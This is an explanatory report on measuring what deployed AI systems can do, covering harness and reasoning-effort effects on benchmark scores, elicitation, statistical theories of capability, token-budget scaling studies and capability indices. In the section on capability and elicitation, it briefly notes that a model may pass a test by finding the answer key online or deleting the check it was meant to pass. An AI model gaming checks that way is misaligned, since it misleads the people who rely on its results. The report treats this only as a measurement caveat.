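# Measuring what a deployed AI system can do, and keeping the measurement visible to operators and users

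## What is measured when a deployed AI system's capability is measured?

Capability evaluation tests what kinds of task AI systems can do and how well they do them. Most of this testing now concerns large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions, write software and operate computers. A developer typically tests a new model shortly before release and publishes the results. The public then uses the model inside a product, such as a chat application or a coding assistant, where a company has chosen its settings, written standing instructions for it and connected it to tools. A *deployed system* is the model together with these settings, instructions and tools, and the servers that run it. Its *capability* is what it can achieve on a kind of task under stated conditions, and these conditions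 cause most of the difficulty in measuring it.

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are often parts of words. *Inference* is running a trained model on a task, and *inference compute* is the computation this takes, which evaluators often count in tokens. Many current models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, and a *reasoning effort* setting controls how much they write. A *scaffold*, or *harness*, is the software around the model. It gives the model its task, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results, and determines how much of the earlier work is included in the model's input at the next step. A *configuration* is a particular choice of model version, reasoning effort, instructions, tools and limits. An *operator* builds on or runs a deployed system for other people, and a *user* gives it tasks.

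### One model, three configurations

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its tasks are small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by acting. The score compares the player's efficiency with that of human testers. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported results for OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the foundation's Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With another harness, the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9% at high effort.

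The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable (compaction). The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 and the 62.7% run about $26,100, so extra spending does not explain the gap. More reasoning effort did not always raise the score either. With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with effort set to "none" (35.2%) than at "low", while with the Provider Adapter every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

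Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the mechanism for a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was measuring its own product and had reason to prefer a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

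ARC Prize publishes both scores for Astra because they measure different things. The Standard harness score shows how models from different companies compare under one minimal interface, while the other shows how well a model does with the memory features its provider built for it. The two are easily confused when a score is reported without its harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9%. Press reports then compared that number with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold difference but well below the nearly thirteenfold one that was reported.

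### Capability, performance and elicitation

A capability test uses what a system did as evidence of what it would do, but a system can fail a test despite having the capability, or pass without having it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in 1965 between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether a model can keep track of another person's false belief. A model that has not been trained to follow instructions may fail such a test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns the higher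 probability to the correct continuation.

Failures on practical tasks often have little to do with the skill being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents (models that act through tools over many steps) that stop at a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a badly built button. A failure may show only that the system lacked time, tools or clear instructions.

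Success is better evidence, within limits. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review and into the App Store, with a single avoidable human intervention. This shows that the task is possible under those conditions, but not how often the agent would succeed again. If a system succeeds at a task in one attempt out of five, an evaluator who makes ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one success, while a user who makes one attempt has an 80% chance of failure. If a model succeeds by finding the answer key online or deleting the check it was supposed to pass, it has shown a capability other than the intended one.

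*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do. One AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists extra training on the capability in question, optimised prompts, several copies of the model working together, and whatever tools help most. Elicitation is the closest practical substitute for "trying" in the philosophical definition, because the evaluator removes, one by one, the reasons a model might fail at something it can do. Since no evaluator removes them all, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's result as a lower bound, which an outsider with a better scaffold or more compute may exceed.

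Elicitation can also inflate a result, because an evaluator who adjusts the prompt until the score on the test questions rises has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends separate sets of questions: a handful for exploring, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% held back until the final run.

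### A score as an inference

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score, even from a properly conducted evaluation, is a statistical inference about capability, which is not observed directly. The inference depends on a theory of what being capable means, and they complain that most evaluators never state theirs.

The usual unstated theory comes from the testing of people. Classical test theory holds that the observed score on question *i* is a true score plus random error:

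φᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ

The theory assumes that the error averages zero and is unrelated to ability. The natural estimate of capability is then the average score over all the questions, and its uncertainty is sampling noise that shrinks as the evaluator adds questions. A benchmark percentage with an error bar reports this estimate and its uncertainty.

Another theory yields another estimate from the same answers. Item response theory makes the probability of a correct answer depend on the test-taker's ability θ and on the question:

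Pr(correct) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the question's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The estimate is now θ, and hard questions count for more. In Jo and Wilson's data, one model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a lower ability estimate on the task with the easier questions. They also fitted theories that split capability into separate skills. Under one theory, poor results at recommending films could only be explained by weak social reasoning. When another theory added a skill for world knowledge, the estimate of social reasoning rose markedly, even though the models' answers were the same.

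All these theories treat mistakes as noise, and for language models Jo and Wilson think that is false. They add terms for systematic shifts:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The term s(xᵢ) is the effect of the question's particular wording, r(h) is the effect of settings, and g(c) is the effect of context, such as the operator's standing instructions. Adding more questions does not remove these effects. A benchmark normally has one wording per question, and the same few people wrote all of them.

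Jo and Wilson use question wording as their worked example. One question asks which word has more letters, "fit" or "rice"; a reworded version asks which is longer. They took eight simple tasks of this sort and gave each question, in 20 rewordings, to seven small open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then compared each model's score on the original wording with its average over the rewordings. The two differed by as much as 15 percentage points, and rewording raised some models' scores while lowering others' on the same task. Rankings also changed: on a task about judging causes, a smaller Qwen model beat the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original questions but lost to it on the reworded ones. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled whole questions, each with all its rewordings, so that 20 versions of one question would not count as 20 independent observations.

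Fifteen points is probably too high for current systems. A smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both now old, found gaps of roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendation and somewhat larger ones on graduate-level science questions. The repair also assumes, though nobody can check this, that wording effects cancel out over all the ways people would naturally ask a question. But the argument holds even if the wording effect is small. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, settings and harness caused a shift several times larger.

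For a deployed system, it makes sense to average scores over wordings, because users word things in many ways, but not over harnesses. The mean of Astra's three scores is 60%, which describes none of the three configurations and no product that anyone uses. An evaluator has to fix the harness and report it. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card, a short form to accompany published results, on which evaluators state which factors they averaged over and which they held constant.

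One objection is that benchmarks are engineering tools, and that a developer checking whether a new version beats the last one needs a quick, stable number but no theory of ability. Jo and Wilson reply that even this use commits the developer to a view about which variation is noise. The reply seems a little strained for comparisons between versions, but it has much more force when the score is presented to outsiders as a claim about what a model can do. For such claims, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) asks evaluators to test their theory of the ability as well as state it, for instance by checking that scores agree with other measures of the same ability and diverge from measures of different ones. Official practice is moving some way in this direction. NIST, the US standards institute, used an explicit statistical model to analyse 22 AI models on three benchmarks, and its report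 recommends such modelling for more reliable results.

### Model cards and system cards

Most published capability results appear in a *model card* or *system card*, a document that a developer issues with a new model. It typically covers the model's intended uses, test scores, safety testing and safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cites the card for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which included hacking challenges of graded difficulty and a comparison with human experts on questions about biological weapons.

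Such a card describes one moment because it is mainly meant to inform a release decision. Assessors test the launch candidate or a closely related version. The Forum puts the testing period at anywhere from a few days to a couple of weeks for the more demanding assessments. Some tests use a version that no customer will receive, with weaker safety restrictions. Cost keeps the number of configurations small. ARC Prize ran Astra in twelve configurations, six effort settings on each of two harnesses, and its listed costs add up to about $359,000 for one benchmark.

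Results also become outdated. The Forum notes that prompting methods and tools often improve rapidly after a release, so a system may be able to do things months later that it could not do at launch. It suggests giving assessments a limited period of validity. The provider may also change the service. Academic papers do not reliably report when or how a system was tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited published evaluations of language models and found that only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing. Of the full texts on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. The paper argues that, without such details, a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about one test set-up.

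### Who is asking

Safety assessors want to know the most that a system could do, because one success by a determined attacker may be enough to cause harm. To estimate this, they need strong elicitation, many attempts, weakened refusals, and human help past obstacles that an attacker would also overcome. The Forum calls these tests "maximal capability evaluations" and bases the level of effort on what a particular kind of adversary could realistically manage, so each estimate applies to that kind of adversary. The weaker the elicitation, the less evidence a negative result provides that the system lacks a capability.

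An operator deciding whether to put a model into a customer-service product needs a different number, which is the system's average performance, with an error bar, over many tasks like the real ones and in the configuration that customers will get. The result depends on parts of that configuration other than the model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) points out that a chatbot's skill at answering from a company's documents cannot be measured separately from the search function that supplies them, so its tests hold the search function fixed when they compare models. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example because one allows shorter inputs or stores the model's numbers at lower precision. Elicitation is still useful here, but only to make sure that the test reflects how the product would really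 behave.

Users have a narrower question: how likely is the system to succeed at a task of this kind and difficulty, on a single attempt, in the configuration they are using? A benchmark average is a poor substitute for that probability. In the small models that Jo and Wilson tested, rewording a question changed performance on it by 10 to 50 points on average, and the overall score hides this variation. Item response theory does give a probability of success for each question, but the calculation requires the question's difficulty, which nobody has measured for a request that a user has just typed.

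## How does capability change with the compute spent on a task?

A system's chance of succeeding on a single attempt depends partly on how long the attempt may last. The *token budget* is the most tokens a system may use on one attempt. Evaluators set it directly, or indirectly through limits on time, steps or money. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a repair scores zero, the same as an agent that never found the fault.

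The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published a controlled study of this effect in June 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI results from two sets of hacking tasks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at each task under each condition. The budgets were 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the main benchmarks and 50 to 100 million on the hacking tasks, often ten to a thousand times what published tests allow.

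### Longer attempts

Some models in the study had a *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, as small as 200,000 tokens, far below the ten million tokens they were allowed to use. The scaffold therefore used compaction. Whenever the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with the model's own summary of them, at the risk of losing information.

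The scaffold also allowed *repeated submission* of up to 999 answers per attempt, whereas on most benchmarks the first answer ends the attempt. After each answer, the model received a standard prompt to refine it or try a substantially different approach. To stop pointless loops, a second model compared successive answers, and the attempt ended when three in a row were essentially the same.

McFadyen and colleagues ran the five main benchmarks under two conditions. With *no feedback*, the model received the same message after every submission, saying that its answer had been saved, and continued until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself. With *oracle feedback*, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark that gives partial credit, it learned how many points it had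 earned instead. The hacking tasks had oracle feedback only.

### The success curve

The results take the form of a *cumulative success curve*, the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time they have used *t* tokens:

S(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the credit that attempt *i* eventually earns (1 or 0 on most benchmarks), and κᵢ is its token count when it first earns that credit. The term 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The curve can never fall, because an attempt that finds the right answer and later abandons it still counts as a success.

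An evaluator also wants to know whether the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the *cap*. McFadyen and colleagues measure this from the last doubling:

growth at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the height of the curve in percentage points. Dividing the gain from a doubling of tokens by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, gives the gain per tenfold increase.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task with a cap of 10 million tokens, and three succeed, at 0.4, 3 and 8 million tokens. Success is then 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. The last doubling added 20 points, so growth at the cap is 20 / 0.301, or about 66 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Extending that rate to 100 million tokens would give an impossible success rate of 126%. The rate describes only the last doubling, and five attempts are far too few to extrapolate from.

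McFadyen and colleagues say a curve has plateaued if its growth at the cap is below 1 point per tenfold increase in the budget. This standard is demanding. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with five attempts each, two attempts that first succeed in the second half of the budget are enough to classify the curve as still rising, and on their 12 mathematics problems, one such attempt is enough.

*OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, notes that its curves come from looking back over finished runs. They show when those runs succeeded, but an agent instructed to work within a small budget might have planned differently, so the low end of such a curve is an imperfect guide to how a product with a tight limit will perform.

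Even so, a score at one fixed level of spending is sufficient for most purposes if the curve reliably levels off early, according to a note on metrics by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. A single score is less useful if scores keep rising at high levels of spending.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows the average gain across models when the budget rises from what published tests typically use to the much larger one in the study. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the top of the range.

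| Benchmark | Tasks in the study | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 advanced mathematics problems | 1M | 10M | +11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert-level questions | 64K | 5M | +11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | 0.9M–7.3M | 10M | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering tasks | 0.5M–16M | 30M | +0.3 |
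| HealthBench (hard subset) | 100 medical conversations | 16K | 10M | +0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large but uneven. The study's margin on the FrontierMath gain is 11.0 points, almost as much as the gain itself, and each of the 12 problems is worth more than 8 points. On HealthBench, all six models reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. This may be because medical conversations depend on what a model already knows, because the scaffold suited them badly, or because the grading was too coarse to show improvement, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

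The TerminalBench result looks inconsistent with AISI's own summary, mainly because the two start from different budgets. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks, which include TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The 1.3 points cover only the step from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. If the gain per tenfold increase is constant, that implies about 9 points between 1 and 10 million tokens, or roughly a sixth more successes. AISI does not specify whether its 25% means percentage points or a relative improvement. A relative improvement is closer to this estimate, and the curve may also be steeper at low budgets.

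The 1.3-point gain is probably the more misleading of the two figures for TerminalBench. It is measured from 7.3 million tokens, an estimate of what a model uses in 3.3 hours, the longest time limit the public leaderboard sets for any task. The median limit is 15 minutes, so most leaderboard attempts stop far short of 7.3 million tokens. By the study's definition, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

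Readers of published scores can rarely tell how much compute was spent to get a result. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

### Late successes and smooth averages

Hacking tasks provide some of the clearest evidence that models tested on small budgets fail tasks they could solve with larger ones. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work by AISI and Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations. Each gave its own private tasks to models released up to November 2025, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. Models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did.

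The success rates AISI measured rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The samples were large enough to show this trend but, as AISI acknowledges, too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) examines success task by task in two agent evaluations. For any one task, the logarithm of the tokens needed for success varies little between runs. The task's curve is therefore roughly S-shaped: success is rare below a certain budget, rises over a fairly narrow range, and then levels off. Different tasks have their steep sections at different budgets. When these are spread out along the logarithmic scale, the average is close to a straight line, even though individual tasks don't improve steadily with each doubling of the budget.

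*EdgeBench* (2026) found a similar pattern using time instead of tokens. It gave agents 134 tasks, with three 12-hour trials for each model on each task. Individual curves showed long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional regressions, while the average curves were smooth.

A benchmark's average curve is a poor guide to whether more compute will help a user with a particular task. Doubling the budget may turn likely failure into likely success if the task's success rate rises steeply just above the current budget, but it achieves almost nothing if the steep rise is far above it.

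The length of a task gives some indication of where the steep section lies. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. The comparison excludes tasks that no agent solved, and results vary considerably around the trend. But the relationship explains why a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

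Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that the cost of running AI systems also rises when they complete larger tasks. Total token use alone can't distinguish this from heavier spending on tasks of the same size. This complicates any claim that AI systems improve merely because people spend more on running them.

### What newer models gain

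If a newer model scores higher at a given budget, it may be solving more tasks, solving the same tasks more consistently, or finishing sooner. McFadyen and colleagues separate these three possibilities:

- *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts, which rules out most lucky successes.
- *Reliability* is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
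- *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens that a model needs to solve those tasks.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis. The Last Ones was excluded because it is a single task. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 49 percentage points on the shorter hacking tasks and 25 on TerminalBench, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the hacking tasks, but efficiency did not change significantly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

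A small fixed token budget can hide progress, because much of the improvement is in harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. AISI measured this effect on the *time horizon*, here the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that a model completes with an 80% chance of success. On hacking tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the estimated speed of progress depends partly on the evaluator's token budget. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

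Measuring a full curve of capability against compute takes many long runs, so evaluators would like to predict it from short ones. Jorgensen and colleagues report that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, can distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation takes 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each. The short runs are therefore useful for ranking models, but not for predicting how far a new model can go, because new models solve new tasks and Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which.

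### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them on one attempt (*serial* scaling) or on ten independent attempts of 1 million each (*parallel* scaling). One long attempt lets the model build on earlier work and correct mistakes, while with independent attempts a bad early decision spoils only one of them.

Long attempts and repeated short attempts produce different patterns of success. If every short attempt had the same small chance of working, the number of tries needed would vary widely, and the slowest tenth of successes would take at least 22 times as many tries as the fastest tenth. Jorgensen and colleagues find that the number of tokens needed in long attempts varies too little to fit this pattern. A long attempt looks more like steady, somewhat erratic progress towards a goal than a series of independent tries, and they model it as a random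 walk.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same total budget. They counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it, a measure known as pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
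| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

At the largest token budget, ten short attempts did better on average than one long attempt on every benchmark, but the size of the advantage and the budget at which it appeared varied. On HealthBench, splitting the budget helped from about 23,000 tokens in total. On SWE-Bench Pro, it helped only above 23 million, presumably because a short attempt ends before the model has understood the code. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

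The HealthBench gain is probably too high because the model that graded the answers was noisy. Its scores differed from those of stronger graders with a standard deviation of about 0.24, on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 1. Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any one of ten scores passes a threshold, so more attempts mean more chances for a mistakenly high score to count as a success. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because they are as often too high as too low, but this is true of an average, not of pass@10. Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem, since its grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers in a check.

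Long attempts also eventually lose some of their advantage over independent sampling. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their results on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because if ten samples are compared with one more, the best of the eleven is among the ten with probability 10/11, which is odds of ten to one. The agents kept improving throughout, for a while faster than independent sampling, but more slowly than it at larger budgets.

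### When nobody knows the right answer

All these scores give credit for any correct submission, and in half of the attempts on the main benchmarks, the system was told when its answer was right. An attacker often has such a signal, since a break-in either works or fails. A programmer with a good set of tests has something close to it. Someone who asks a medical question normally gets one answer and has no way to check it.

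Oracle feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. After the first submission, further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The models often needed about a dozen answers to get most of this benefit, and a user without an answer key could not tell which one was correct. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback made no significant difference to eventual success.

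In the no-feedback results, only the first answer counts, so the gains from later submissions are lost. Success falls by 12.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro and on HealthBench, 9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, 8.4 on TerminalBench and 5.3 on FrontierMath. These losses are large compared with several of the gains from bigger budgets.

Counting only the last answer gives the model time to revise, but also time to spoil a good answer. McFadyen and colleagues report that scoring by the first or last answer lowered success on most benchmarks. The loss was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. They report no loss on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to settle on a correct answer and keep it. This result can only apply to scoring by the last answer, because 12.7 points were gained after the first. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions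 recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so part of the loss may be avoidable without an answer key.

The main curves best reflect deployed use where the user or the software can check the result. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) gives a small example, testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, on 15 difficult coding tasks. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, reasoning alone solved 73.3% of the tasks, the best of several independent attempts solved 86.7%, and methods that revised the code in response to feedback solved at least 97.8%. Reasoning alone did worse partly because of how the experimenters divided the tokens, and a more generous division raised its score to 86.7%.

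Users may not know where they are on the curve either. If a provider lowers the default reasoning effort in a product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users get less capability from the same model. A better scaffold than the simple one in AISI's study could also shift the whole curve.

### The cost of a success

An operator also has to pay for failed attempts. Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Cost per success is high with a very small token budget because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

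The token limit that uses the fewest tokens per success can be much lower than the limit with the highest success rate. In the earlier example of five attempts, suppose each one stops as soon as it succeeds. With a limit of 1 million tokens per attempt, the five attempts use 4.4 million tokens and produce one success. With a limit of 10 million, they use 31.4 million and produce three, or about 10.5 million per success. An operator who can check answers easily might reasonably choose the lower limit and start again after failures.

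Each success curve also describes only one system, so it doesn't show that systems using more tokens outperform those using fewer. *SREGym* (2026) tested agents on diagnosing and repairing failures in cloud services and found that token use did not predict success across systems. Claude Code did best, but a specialised agent came within six points of it with a small fraction of the tokens. OpenAI's Codex used the most tokens and scored lower than Claude Code.

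A model with a lower price per token can cost more per successful task. In the robot tasks of *OpenRUA*, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token of the three Anthropic models compared, but it succeeded only 24.0% of the time and cost $93.3 per success. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 75.0% of the time, took about a quarter as many turns, and cost $11.2 per success.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

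Developers can also improve results by using more compute in training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift from scaling up the compute used to train AI systems to scaling up the compute used to run them. If inference compute is a good substitute for training compute, the amount of training compute becomes a weaker guide to what a deployed system can do.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated how much extra inference compute can make up for less training compute, using published results on GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. The post describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the two numbers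 differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either value fits an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

Extra inference compute can make up for less training compute only up to a point. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget. These comparisons are between the top scorers in each group, so differences in training methods and data may explain some of the pattern. Two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and scored higher on every benchmark. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token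 on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. The smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, possibly because it was already capable of doing those tasks. Extra inference seems to substitute for training better when tasks are easy than when they are hard.

Falling prices will change which budgets are practical. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the inference cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a result that costs $10 today would cost $1 to $2 in a year, and budgets now used for specialist evaluations could become ordinary product settings. Epoch AI warns that the trend may partly reflect its own reliance on benchmarks, where small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well.

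## How are test results turned into a capability level?

An evaluation usually produces a table of passes and failures, often covering hundreds of tasks. A *capability level* condenses that table into a position on a scale or in a set of ordered bands. To assign a level, evaluators need to know how hard each task is. They can estimate difficulty from the models' own results, the time people need to complete the task, ratings of what the task demands, or expert judgement. The source they choose largely determines what the level can be used for.

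### One scale from many benchmarks

Item response theory takes difficulty from the results themselves. Its usual formula is a slight rearrangement of the one Jo and Wilson use:

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates systems. In this form, ability and difficulty share one scale, so a system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. A system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time when a = 1 and 88% of the time when a = 2.

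Evaluators don't know the systems' abilities or the questions' difficulties beforehand, so they estimate both together by searching for the values that best reproduce the whole table of answers. A question that only strong systems answer correctly gets a high difficulty, and a system that answers such questions correctly gets a high ability.

The standard version assumes that one ability drives all the answers, an assumption evaluators need to check carefully, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). It also assumes that, once a system's ability is fixed, success on one question gives no information about success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this second assumption is doubtful for some AI benchmarks. For instance, when several coding tasks are built on the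 same program, a system will tend to pass or fail them together.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, applies the same curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because developers rarely test old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones.

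The index fills these gaps using models that were tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose model A was tested only on an easy benchmark and model C only on a hard one, so their scores aren't comparable. If model B was tested on both, its two scores indicate how much harder the second benchmark is, which places A and C on the same scale. The actual calculation does this for all the models and benchmarks at once, without using release dates or training compute.

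The index's units are arbitrary, since shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves every predicted score unchanged. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. When a model rises from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

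Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index, even though the questions stayed the same. They also think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet scored well.

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) notes that Epoch AI publishes one index value per model, using the model's best score on each benchmark. If those scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, the value doesn't describe any configuration that anyone can use. Epoch AI also refits the index whenever new data arrive, so a model's value may shift slightly even if none of its own scores have changed. A small shift is therefore not evidence that the model's provider has altered the service.

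### Difficulty measured in human time

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR sets each task's difficulty before any model attempts it, based on how long a skilled person needs. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then uses a separate set of development tasks to choose a scaffold for the model, and runs the model six times on each test task.

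METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the item response curve with the logarithm of human time, ln t, as the difficulty. The length h is the 50% time horizon, at which the model has an even chance, and β is the steepness of the curve. Solving for an 80% chance gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

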